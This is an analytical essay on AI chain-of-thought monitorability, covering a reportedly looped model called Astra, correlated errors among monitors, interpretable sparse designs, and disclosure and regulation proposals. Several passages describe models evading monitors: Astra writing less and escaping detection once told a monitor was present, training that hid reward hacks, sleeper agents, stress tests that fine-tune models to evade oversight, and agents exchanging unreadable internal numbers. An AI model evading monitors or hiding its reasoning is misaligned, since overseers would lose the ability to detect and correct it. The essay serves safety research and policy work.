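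Better use of the layers seems more likely. Language models don't automatically learn to use all their layers for a calculation, and better training could let Astra use layers that GPT-4 didn't. Astra can also start calculating while it reads the list, with its later layers working on partial results from earlier tokens. A shared cache would produce a similar advantage, so the test can't rule one out. The test does show that we can infer little from "within a factor of two" about how much reasoning a model can do without text.

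### OpenAI's November study

OpenAI later tested its explanation more systematically. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) examined four possible influences: pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training data generated by other models. It measured their effects on two proxies for monitorability. The first, how well a model reasons without a chain of thought, indicates how much the model needs one. The second, controllability, indicates how well the model could disguise its chain of thought.

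Reasoning without text improved when the base model (the model after pretraining) had lower perplexity, which falls as the loss falls. Some architectural changes also improved it. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase controllability. The researchers concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up.

This position is more qualified than Korbak's in September. OpenAI now accepts that architecture can increase unwritten reasoning, but that doesn't show how much Astra's design increased it. Architecture is also unlikely to be the main cause of the jump in controllability, since the study found other influences on that proxy.

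Both proxies measure what a model could do, and Pachocki and colleagues call them imperfect. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its working, and a model that can follow instructions about its reasoning may never use that ability to deceive. The system card's direct tests are better evidence that monitorability fell than the November study, which is more useful for understanding why.

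### Perplexity and unwritten reasoning

Lower perplexity should plausibly go with more unwritten reasoning, because ordinary text often gives a result without the steps that led to it. To predict the word after "the twelfth prime number is", a model must either remember that the answer is 37 or work it out in a single pass. Pretraining rewards both, so a model that gets better at predicting text should also get better at short calculations that it doesn't write down.

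On 5 December draganover collected evidence that the relationship holds across many models, and argued that architectural improvements can add to it. Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), a summary written by an AI model, gives some of the figures. Without visible reasoning, an internal OpenAI model can do tasks that take a person about 25 minutes, with an uncertainty range of 15 to 50 minutes. If the trend continues, models will be able to do tasks that take a person an hour in 2027. A separate check measured the perplexity of 25 open-weight models on one alignment team's internal code, documents and messages. Private text like this is useful because the models are unlikely to have seen it in training.

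OpenAI's explanation has some support, because its pretraining improved a great deal at about the right time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that perplexity changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved greatly by GPT-6.2. Astra's better pretraining would have increased its unwritten reasoning even without a loop.

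Astra nevertheless seems to do more unwritten reasoning than its perplexity predicts. OpenAI included Astra when fitting its published trend line, which pulled the line towards Astra. When draganover fitted the line without Astra, Astra was about 6.6 standard deviations above it on one benchmark, according to Barlark, and the later GPT-6.2 Astra was about 8 standard deviations above it on another.

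These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. OpenAI has published perplexities for only 13 of its models, so the slope of a line fitted without the newest ones is uncertain. If the true relationship curves upwards, Astra could be on the curve and still be far above a straight line. The standard deviation measures how much the earlier models scatter around the line, so if they scatter very little, even a small excess could be many standard deviations. The excess is a good reason to suspect that something else changed, but it doesn't measure how much the loop added.

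Perplexity is also a poor way to separate architecture from capability, because a better architecture can lower perplexity. Suppose a loop improves a model's predictions, and the better predictions come with more unwritten reasoning. An analysis that adjusts for perplexity would attribute all of that increase to pretraining, even though the choice of architecture caused it. The analysis would attribute to architecture only an increase beyond what the lower perplexity predicts.

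### How much of the decline came from architecture

The best guess is that architecture accounts for less than half of the decline, probably mostly through unwritten reasoning, though the evidence doesn't support a precise figure. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data better explain the rise in controllability. Better pretraining would have produced much of the growth in unwritten reasoning anyway, and the reported limit on depth allows only a modest loop.

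Some of that growth remains unexplained. One outside estimate, based on Astra's general capability, put its expected time horizon without a chain of thought at 5 to 9 minutes, but AISI measured 30 minutes, roughly three to six times as long. Contaminated test problems could explain part of the gap, but not Astra's lead on LatentMathBench. The loop is an obvious candidate for some of the rest, as are training changes that OpenAI hasn't described.

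OpenAI could narrow this down by training two smaller models on the same data, one with a loop and one without, and running the same monitorability tests on both. Comparing them at equal perplexity would show how the loop affects monitorability apart from improving prediction. A developer deciding whether to use a loop would care more about its total effect, which OpenAI could measure by comparing the models at equal training compute.

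## Arguments that a stable architecture helps or harms safety

Researchers who objected to Astra's reported loop were in effect defending the ordinary transformer, mainly out of concern for the chain of thought. A more general argument is that safety benefits when labs keep one architecture for a long time. This argument is reasonable but weaker than it first appears, and a stable architecture also has drawbacks.

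### The case for stability

The general argument has four premises:

1. Safety research takes years to produce methods that developers can rely on.
2. Some of its results hold only for one architecture.
3. While the architecture stays the same, such results accumulate.
4. People can forecast the capabilities of a familiar design better than those of a new one, which gives them more time to prepare.

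This version of the argument is a reconstruction. Korbak and colleagues argue more narrowly that developers should weigh whether to proceed with an architecture whose reasoning people can't read.

Safety research can be slow, as the history of interpretability shows. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers found the induction circuit in a two-layer transformer in 2021, four years after the transformer appeared, and could extract features from models with billions of parameters by mid-2024. Even tiny networks have taken years to explain. In 2023 one team described how small networks learn the operations of mathematical groups, which generalise addition. A second team argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete, and in 2025 a third showed that the explanations from both earlier teams were incomplete. The teams could correct one another partly because they were all studying the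 same kind of network. If AI systems do more of this work, it should go faster, but so should adapting methods to a new architecture.

It is less clear how many results depend on the architecture. In the transfer experiments, most tools carried over with some adaptation, but researchers had to recheck findings about circuits. Similarly, when circuit research moved from convolutional networks, which process images, to transformers, researchers kept the general approach but had to develop new methods. Barez and colleagues note that transformer-specific descriptions of circuits don't apply directly to convolutional networks.

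A stable architecture doesn't guarantee that safety results accumulate, because a probe can stop working after an ordinary model update. Attackers accumulate knowledge too. Barez and colleagues warn that a published analysis of how a model refuses dangerous requests could help attackers avoid triggering the refusal. Such knowledge probably stays useful for longer if the architecture doesn't change.

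Familiar designs are easier to forecast, but developers can also make rough forecasts for new ones. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) used small runs to predict the loss of an unusual diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, and came within 0.11 of the true value. That isn't very precise, since 0.11 is more than a sixth of the difference in loss between the 1-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter models in the worked example on scaling laws.

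Loss is a poor guide to particular abilities, even in an ordinary transformer. Barez and colleagues describe how the attention heads in the induction circuit form abruptly during training, just as the model gets much better at learning from its prompt. A developer could correctly forecast a transformer's total loss and still not know when a dangerous ability will appear.

### Shared weaknesses

If nearly all models are transformers, a flaw in the transformer could affect all of them at once, including the models that developers use to monitor other models. Researchers call this dependence monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits the formal theory to Kleinberg and Raghavan. They showed in 2021 that a scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off when everyone uses it, because everyone then makes the same mistakes.

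The largest study of shared errors, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, two models with the same base architecture agreed 7.6 percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs, and two from the same company agreed 6.6 points more often. Accuracy can matter more than architecture or developer. By the fitted formula, two models that are each two standard deviations more accurate than average agree about 15 points more often, even if they have different architectures and developers. The most capable models may therefore make the most similar mistakes.

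The effect of architecture is hard to interpret because the labels probably distinguish mainly between families of transformer, so the study doesn't show how different a model without attention would be. Models with the same label may also share trained weights. On Helm, for example, a Llama model that handles images and the text-only model it was apparently built from chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time.

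Random choice is also a questionable baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose that 70% of people who get a question wrong choose one particular answer, and 15% choose each of the other two. Two people who have learned nothing from each other will then agree

0.70² + 0.15² + 0.15² = 53.5%

of the time, which is not far below the 60% on Helm. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the general point that estimates of monoculture can almost disappear, depending on what the analyst treats as independence and which models and questions the analyst includes. However, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites studies that calculated a separate chance level for each pair of models and still found too many identical errors across companies.

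Forecasting tests have a similar problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It suggests overlapping training data, similar post-training and similar architecture as possible causes, but comparing three finished models can't separate their effects. Even independent forecasters would show some correlation, because an event that surprises everyone makes them all wrong in the same direction.

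Correlated errors matter for safety because developers often rely on several safeguards at once. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.588 between the errors of copies of a Llama model. If ρ is the correlation, N copies are worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters, so ten copies of this model are worth only 1.6. Now suppose that two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their errors are independent, both miss 1% of the actions. With a correlation of 0.588, they both miss

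0.1² + 0.588 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 6.3%

Adding a second monitor of the same kind therefore helps much less than it seems to. Kim and colleagues found a related problem when models graded other models' answers. A grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. The effect was stronger when the grader and the graded model came from the same company or had the same architecture.

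These findings are fairly good evidence that current models share weaknesses, but weak evidence that the transformer causes them. The prediction-market paper's title names preference optimisation, a form of post-training, as the cause, and the paper on generative processes describes architectural labels as weak proxies for independence. A lab that trained a new architecture on the same text with the same methods would probably reproduce many of the same errors.

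### Research that a switch could strand

A long period of stability could also make an eventual switch more damaging. Barez and colleagues divide interpretability research into six broad approaches. The aims of all six would apply to almost any architecture, but the leading work in each is almost entirely about transformers. This is understandable because other researchers can more easily reuse work on a familiar design.

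But losing results in a switch isn't by itself a good argument for switching often. Suppose researchers produce ten useful results a year, three of which work only on the current architecture. After ten years on one architecture they have 100 results, and a switch leaves them with 70. If labs had switched every two years instead, researchers would have had only 76 results just before the switch in year ten, and the same 70 after it.

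The greater danger is that people may depend on the 30 results that stop working. Barez and colleagues point out that interpretability tools can fail silently. For example, a steering vector that has stopped working produces no error message. A lab that had changed architecture several times would at least expect to recheck its tools.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Stability could also keep out designs safer than current ones. Switching costs, tuned kernels and established scaling laws discourage labs from adopting more transparent designs as well as designs with more hidden reasoning.

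OpenAI built one such design in November 2025. In an ordinary transformer, each neuron connects to thousands of others and usually takes part in many unrelated tasks, which makes its role hard to describe. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced the weights of most of these connections to zero.

The researchers trained small models, similar in design to GPT-2, on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the weights furthest from zero in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually reduced the number they kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also set about three-quarters of the activations to zero. With so few connections, a model can't easily spread one concept over many neurons.

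To measure the effect, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each. In one, the model had to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it by freezing as many parts of the model as possible at their average values while keeping the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. The circuits in a sparse model were about a sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary (dense) model with the same pretraining loss.

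The quotation-mark circuit is small enough to describe completely:

1. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another gives a positive number for a double mark and a negative number for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value.
3. At the end of the quoted text, this head finds the opening mark and copies its type, so the model predicts the matching mark.

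These parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. When Gao and colleagues removed only the circuits from the model, it did much worse on the tasks, which shows that it relied on the circuits. Barez and colleagues mention that researchers had found neurons for quotation marks and brackets in recurrent networks by about 2016. Language models with different architectures therefore seem to keep track of some of the same things, even if they use different mechanisms.

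Another circuit tracks how deeply a list is nested. It averages a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and lead the model to close too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar capability. This is better evidence than the leaderboard comparisons that transformers share a weakness, because the prediction was based on a known mechanism. Attention computes weighted averages, so other transformers could easily have the same problem, though the researchers didn't trace the mechanism in the dense models.

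Gao and colleagues could only partly explain another circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds text or a set. Each of the three circuits they studied by hand took them about a day. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights could be understood one at a time, which isn't true of dense models.

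A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model of the same capability. If a frontier training run costs $500 million, as in the earlier break-even example, an equally capable sparse model would cost $50 billion to $500 billion to train.

Much of the problem is hardware. A GPU's fast matrix units need regular blocks of numbers, but the nonzero weights in a sparse model are scattered. The software must either multiply mostly zeros or use the chip's much slower ordinary units. Gao and colleagues found that the ordinary units were the better choice when fewer than 1% of the weights remain. A special chip would help only partly, because it would need extra wiring to bring any weight to any arithmetic unit. Training also still involves multiplying full matrices to work out which weights to keep.

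Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities. They haven't yet scaled these models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. At a fixed size, making a model sparser makes it less capable, although making the whole network larger improves both capability and interpretability.

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposes reducing the cost of sparse models by training them more efficiently or by extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. Gao and colleagues made a first attempt at extraction. They trained a sparse model alongside a finished dense one, with small networks that translated activations between the two at every layer. They then changed the activation that represented the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model.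 This made the dense model much more likely to choose the other mark, though a similar edit on another task had a weaker effect. They suggest training such sparse models only on important behaviours, such as deception. A frontier lab could then use a transparent model to study its main model without changing the main model's architecture.

### Steerling-8B

The company Guide Labs took a much cheaper approach with the diffusion model whose loss Madsen and colleagues forecast. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced its release in February 2026, after training on 1.35 trillion tokens. The model has a transformer inside, but just before the output, an extra module rewrites the final list of numbers as a sum of concepts. The score for a possible output token y is

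score(y) = Σ kᵢ (Kᵢ · W_y) + Σ uⱼ (Uⱼ · W_y) + ε · W_y

Here kᵢ is the strength of a concept with a human label, Kᵢ is the list of numbers for that concept, and W_y is the list for the token. The u and U terms play the same roles for concepts the model found by itself, and ε is the remainder. If a weather concept has a strength of 2 and the product of its list with the list for "rain" is 1.5, the concept adds exactly 3 to the score of "rain". To provide the labels, Guide Labs built a system that marked more than a trillion tokens of text with over 33,000 concepts.

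The module makes up 4% of the model's parameters. In smaller-scale tests, Madsen and colleagues found that it slightly worsened the scaling curve, by an amount that did not grow with computing power. On average, the finished model scored within about 10% of open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

Steerling is cheaper because it makes much less of the computation readable. The formula explains the last step exactly, but the transformer layers that set the concept strengths are as opaque as in any other model. Madsen and colleagues measure how much of each prediction goes through concepts, but they include unlabelled concepts, so a high score doesn't mean people can understand the prediction.

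A forum post about the release, *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts have no real effect on its decisions. This is only partly right, because the concepts contribute directly to the output scores. But a number labeled "weather" could also carry unrelated information, which Madsen and colleagues call concept leakage. They try to limit it by replacing the model's own values with the correct labels in some training steps.

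### Why frontier labs don't use these designs

As Barez and colleagues note, deployed systems still use conventional dense designs. Cost is enough to explain why labs haven't adopted weight-sparse transformers, but it doesn't explain well why they haven't adopted Steerling's concept module. The most likely reason is that they see little benefit in it. Nobody has shown that the module works in a frontier model, it needs a huge amount of labelled text, and it would reveal little about a long chain of reasoning. Customers are also much more willing to pay for capability than for internals that people can interpret.

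Neither obstacle has much to do with attachment to the transformer. Gao and colleagues kept full attention and the usual order of operations, so their design is a component change by the earlier definition. Madsen and colleagues also tested their module on models that write token by token. Barez and colleagues describe an even smaller change, in which researchers fine-tune a trained transformer so that each head attends to only a few tokens, with little loss of performance. The incentives that keep architectures stable therefore exclude some transparent designs, but a lab could get some transparency without a new architecture.

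Small architectural changes can help less than they appear to, however. In an earlier design called SoLU, a different activation function made more neurons respond to a single concept. But very small activations still carried other information, and a normalisation step then amplified them. A lab that adopted such a component without checking the rest of the network could easily overestimate how much of the model it understood.

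### A choice between two labs

A thought experiment helps separate the value of stability from the value of understanding a model. Two labs have equally capable models. One uses an opaque design that researchers have studied for ten years, and the other a new design with readable internals. Which model should a safety researcher prefer?

It depends mainly on how likely it is that the new model's internals can be trusted. Suppose that ten years of work on the old design lets researchers catch 60% of deceptive plans. They would catch 90% in the new model if its internals mean what they seem to mean, but only 30% if they are misleading. With q as the probability that they can be trusted, the new design is better if

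90q + 30(1 − q) > 60

or if q is above 50%. These numbers are invented, but they show why experiments that remove or change part of a model are so valuable. For the quotation-mark circuit, Gao and colleagues could show that the model needed it, so q would be high for that one behaviour. For a plan to deceive its developer, nobody has a comparable result in any design.

If both designs were equally opaque, the researcher should clearly prefer the old one, because the only difference would be that it had been studied for ten years. Stability is therefore valuable mainly as a way to gain understanding, and it loses most of its value when researchers can gain the same understanding faster another way. This is an inference from the example, but it is compatible with Barez and colleagues' view that transparent designs and the study of finished models complement each other.

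### Stable designs with changing behaviour

Models' behaviour depends heavily on training, which weakens the argument sometimes made that a stable architecture makes them behave predictably. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which training alone, with no new architecture, produced "sleeper agents", models with deceptive behaviour that standard tests did not reveal. Researchers later detected the behaviour from the models' activations. In a small run described in Google's Gemini 4 Argon safety card, training on the chain of thought also made a model less open about its reward hacks, with no change to its design.

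Behaviour can also stay much the same when the internal structure changes greatly. Gao and colleagues compared how well sparse and dense models predicted individual tokens. Mostly the same tokens were hard for both to predict, and the losses of a sparse and a dense model were about as strongly correlated as those of two dense models from different training runs. Difficulty seems to have depended more on the training text than on the number of connections. The experiment covers only small models trained on code, so it is weak evidence about complex behaviour such as deception.

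Architecture sets some limits that training can't change, such as the longest chain of reasoning a model can carry out without writing it down. But training determines what the model does within those limits. A lab that keeps its architecture for years and changes its reinforcement learning every few months can reuse many of its tools, but it has to retest behaviour with each new model.

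## Proposals to disclose or limit architectural changes

A lab that believes readable reasoning makes everyone safer can still adopt a design that makes reasoning harder to read, because it may otherwise lose customers to labs that do. Most proposals for governing architecture try to change this incentive, either by letting outsiders see what labs are building or by setting a limit that applies to every lab.

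### Why a careful lab might switch anyway

Suppose two labs each choose between a readable design, whose long reasoning has to appear in text, and an opaque design that performs better. Each lab earns 10 if both stay readable. A lab that switches alone takes business worth 4 from the other. Each switch also reduces both labs' earnings by 3, because an accident with a model that nobody could monitor would hurt the whole industry.

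| | Lab B stays readable | Lab B switches |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A stays readable | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 3, B earns 11 |
| Lab A switches | A earns 11, B earns 3 | A earns 4, B earns 4 |

Lab A earns more by switching whatever Lab B does. It earns 11 instead of 10 if Lab B doesn't switch, and 4 instead of 3 if Lab B does. Lab B faces the same choice, so both switch, and each earns 4 instead of the 10 it would have earned if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies whenever the business a lab wins by switching (4 here) is worth more than its own share of the harm (3).

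Making readable models more competitive could change the outcome. If the opaque design won business worth only 2, a lab that switched alone would earn 9, which is less than it would earn by staying readable. Cheaper ways to keep models monitorable would also help. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes an extra stage of post-training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. The method improved monitorability in all three models tested, where earlier training had made the reasoning harder to monitor, for example by compressing it. The result may not carry over to models that are opaque because of their architecture.

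A penalty of 2 for switching, from either a regulator or customers, would also be enough. Labs may already face such a penalty. Pachocki and colleagues call monitorability a core pillar of OpenAI's safety cases, so OpenAI would find it harder to justify training or releasing a model it couldn't monitor. Micah Carroll, a safety researcher at OpenAI, expects monitorability to become a major bottleneck for responsible developers quite soon.

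Repeated model releases can also change the outcome. A lab that switches secretly gains 1 in the current generation. If its rival finds out and switches too, both earn 4 in the next generation, a loss of 6 for the first lab. Over those two generations alone, switching secretly leaves the lab worse off on average if the chance of discovery is above one in six. Even fairly weak disclosure could therefore keep both labs' models readable.

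But a false rumour could make a lab switch architectures in response to a change its rival never made. Pachocki replied quickly to the report about Astra's loop to try to prevent such a race. Forkast has already reported, citing The Information, that Anthropic and Google DeepMind are exploring similar techniques. This second-hand report is weak evidence, but a rival with no better information might still act on it.

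### What Redwood Research wants developers to publish

The most detailed disclosure plan is Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), which appeared a week after Astra's release. It would have developers do three things:

1. Report how far their architectures allow latent reasoning, or latent communication, in which agents exchange internal numbers instead of text.
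2. Share their evidence on how monitorability varies with architecture and training.
3. Publish a policy on designs that could allow much more latent reasoning.

The main measure in the first report would be opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation between readable points. The report would cover all of the company's general-purpose models, including research prototypes, that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Redwood Research includes prototypes partly because a company can drop a risky design more easily early in its development.

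Outside evaluators would verify the figures, but they might not need to see the architecture. Interviews with employees could be enough if employees also had a way to report false statements to the evaluators. A developer could give each depth as a multiple of an open model's depth, such as "twice that of Kimi K3", as long as it calculated both the same way. It would also say whether its agents exchange internal numbers, store shared memories as internal numbers, or receive parts of one another's KV caches.

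Developers could also, or instead, measure how well their models do without a chain of thought. If a new architecture raised the score by much more than the gain in general capability would predict, it probably allows more latent reasoning.

The second report would include stress tests. Testers give a model an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and try to get it to finish the side task without a monitor noticing. They might start by asking it to avoid detection, then search for a better prompt, and finally fine-tune the model to evade the monitor. Redwood Research considers some training necessary because a model might deliberately do badly on the test. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, run their own experiments and publish their findings with trade secrets removed. They would do this regularly, perhaps every six months, and possibly also whenever a new design greatly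 increased depth.

In the policy, a developer would explain which designs it considers risky, what test results would clear them, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. It would also indicate roughly how much it invests in such designs, for example as a share of its research computing power.

On 5 December draganover made a narrower request, asking all frontier labs to publish how their base models' perplexity relates to the length of the tasks they can do without a chain of thought. OpenAI has already published this. The figures would reveal little about a model's design, but they wouldn't cover communication between agents.

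### Limits, audits and mandatory standards

Disclosure alone would not stop a lab from adopting a new architecture. Tomek Korbak wanted frontier labs to commit to never training a frontier-scale recurrent model. Carroll wants developers to agree on bounds for monitorability, which would allow any architecture that stayed within them. Neither specified a numerical limit or who would check compliance. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project urged Pachocki to help set up an industry standard and pointed out that it would need careful technical specifications as well as political will.

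An industry body could write those specifications. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in September, leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before deployment. The talks grew out of an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposing a US-led organisation similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees brokers. Hassabis wrote about testing capabilities, so the body wouldn't necessarily examine architecture. Testing would also happen just before deployment, when changing a model's design is expensive.

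Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, wants legislation under which independent experts would scrutinise labs' architectural decisions and report candidly to the government and the public. He compared the argument over Astra to people debating companies' finances on social media without audited accounts. Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* calls for widely mandated safety standards that developers must meet before they continue, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies.

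Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that it is too early to talk of auditing AI companies. Financial auditors have agreed rules for what counts as revenue or debt, but AI companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra wants companies to share their evidence first, so that researchers can develop standards from it. Depth is a partial exception, because an auditor can check a calculation of it even if experts disagree about how much depth is dangerous.

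The UK AI Security Institute's work on Astra shows how much an outside check depends on access. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing from the interface the institute used. It adds that the institute made no claim about the model's overall monitorability. A law that required audits but not access could easily produce equally incomplete results.

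### What developers have promised

OpenAI has made the most specific promise so far, saying in the system card that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate that a model's alignment generalises. It doesn't say where the limit is, which tests would show that a model had crossed it, or who would decide. OpenAI could also pass the limit if it thought it had found a good substitute for monitoring. That could be reasonable, but outsiders would have trouble telling whether OpenAI had kept its promise. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also calls preserving the monitorability of the chain of thought a core goal of its research.

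Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind appears to have published its own limit on architectural changes. Their researchers' work on monitorability, including Google DeepMind's measure of depth, doesn't bind either company.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, has published the closest thing to a shared position. Its issue brief on chain-of-thought monitorability recommends that developers, "all else equal", prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning, until interpretability methods offer similar insight. The brief also recommends reporting monitorability scores in model cards once standard tests exist.

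The words "all else equal" greatly weaken this recommendation. Labs are tempted by opaque designs that perform better or cost less, and in those cases all else is not equal. The brief goes a little further in one example, where a developer gives up a slight gain in capability to avoid making the chain of thought much less legible. But it also says that other considerations may override its recommendations, so a company could follow it and still adopt an opaque design with a large advantage.

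### What the law requires

Constantin reports that under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers send the European Commission's AI Office the evaluations and reports that Korbak and colleagues recommended. Companies sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

In the Model Report, a filing under the code, developers of the most capable models describe the model's architecture in general terms and explain how the model differs from their other models. They also summarise any new architecture that substantially improves efficiency or capability, and report changes that could make safety measures less effective. The code's example of such a change is a chain of thought that has become less legible.

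A looped frontier model would probably belong in such a report, but the code sets no maximum depth and requires no particular depth calculation. The duty to report arises when a company brings a model to the EU market, so it might not cover a prototype that stays inside the company. The report goes to the AI Office and not to the public, so it can help a regulator act but does little to reassure a rival lab.

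US state AI safety laws focus on what happens after something goes wrong. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) finds that they require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. A model's architecture affects how much evidence investigators have to work with. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, wrote that the investigators relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought. Even a strict duty to keep records would achieve little if a model's reasoning left nothing that investigators could read. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues on similar grounds that making AI more capable must not make it harder for people to scrutinise.

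### Would a limit on depth work?

A fixed limit could ban harmless designs and allow worrying ones. If regulators capped depth at 10,000, measured by Redwood Research's rules, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would exceed the cap because of its harmless normalisation steps alone. But a developer could take a model as shallow as Gemma 3 1B, run all its layers five times, and stay below the cap at about 9,600. A cap could also rule out loops that save memory without making the model much harder to monitor.

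It would be better to use depth to trigger a review. Redwood Research's plan allows for this, because a developer could use stress tests to show that a deep design doesn't reduce monitorability. But someone then has to judge the tests, and companies under commercial pressure would tend to judge them generously, which is a good reason to have outsiders do it.

Measuring depth also misses some important changes. Redwood Research acknowledges that its measure would not detect if deeply recurrent models switched from communicating in text to communicating in internal numbers. Agents that share parts of their KV caches might also communicate in ways nobody can read while adding little depth. A shallow model could also inherit dangerous behaviour by training on a deep model's outputs, so Redwood Research suggests that companies disclose when they train models this way.

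Behavioural tests can catch some problems that measuring depth misses, but a model can influence their results. In one test, OpenAI told Astra to exploit a planted weakness, and a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught every successful attack. When OpenAI added a message saying that such a monitor was in use, Astra wrote much less and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks, although OpenAI hadn't asked it to hide anything. A model can't change its own depth in this way, so developers should report both depth and behavioural test results.

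Some people doubt that the chain of thought is worth protecting. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI considers it too fragile to be a sound basis for long-term safety and thinks strategies that depend on keeping it legible will eventually fail. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that this is no reason to break a useful method before a replacement exists. Shavit's reply is convincing for the near term, but Achiam's point is a reason to review any limit on architectural changes regularly and to avoid writing a specific monitoring method permanently into law.

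### Trade secrets and antitrust

Achiam also warns that publishing technical methods helps other developers reach frontier capabilities, and would allow publication only when the public interest is extraordinary. Redwood Research accepts that its plan would reveal some intellectual property but considers the public interest strong enough to justify this. A depth twice that of an open model could come from a loop or from more layers, so disclosing depth alone would give competitors little help. Disclosing the share of research computing power devoted to opaque designs would reveal more, because it shows where a company expects to find gains. Companies could share that figure with evaluators in confidence.

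A shared limit raises a different legal problem because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. A promise among the leading labs not to build recurrent models could look like an agreement to withhold a better product. A safety motive isn't necessarily a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

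Labs have options that carry less legal risk than a pact. Each company can independently set a limit and announce it, though such promises can hold back a race only if they are specific enough for rivals to check. OpenAI has not specified its limit, so rivals cannot check it. Developers can also work on common ways to measure depth without agreeing on what to build. If they want the same limit to bind everyone, the safest way is to have a government impose it.
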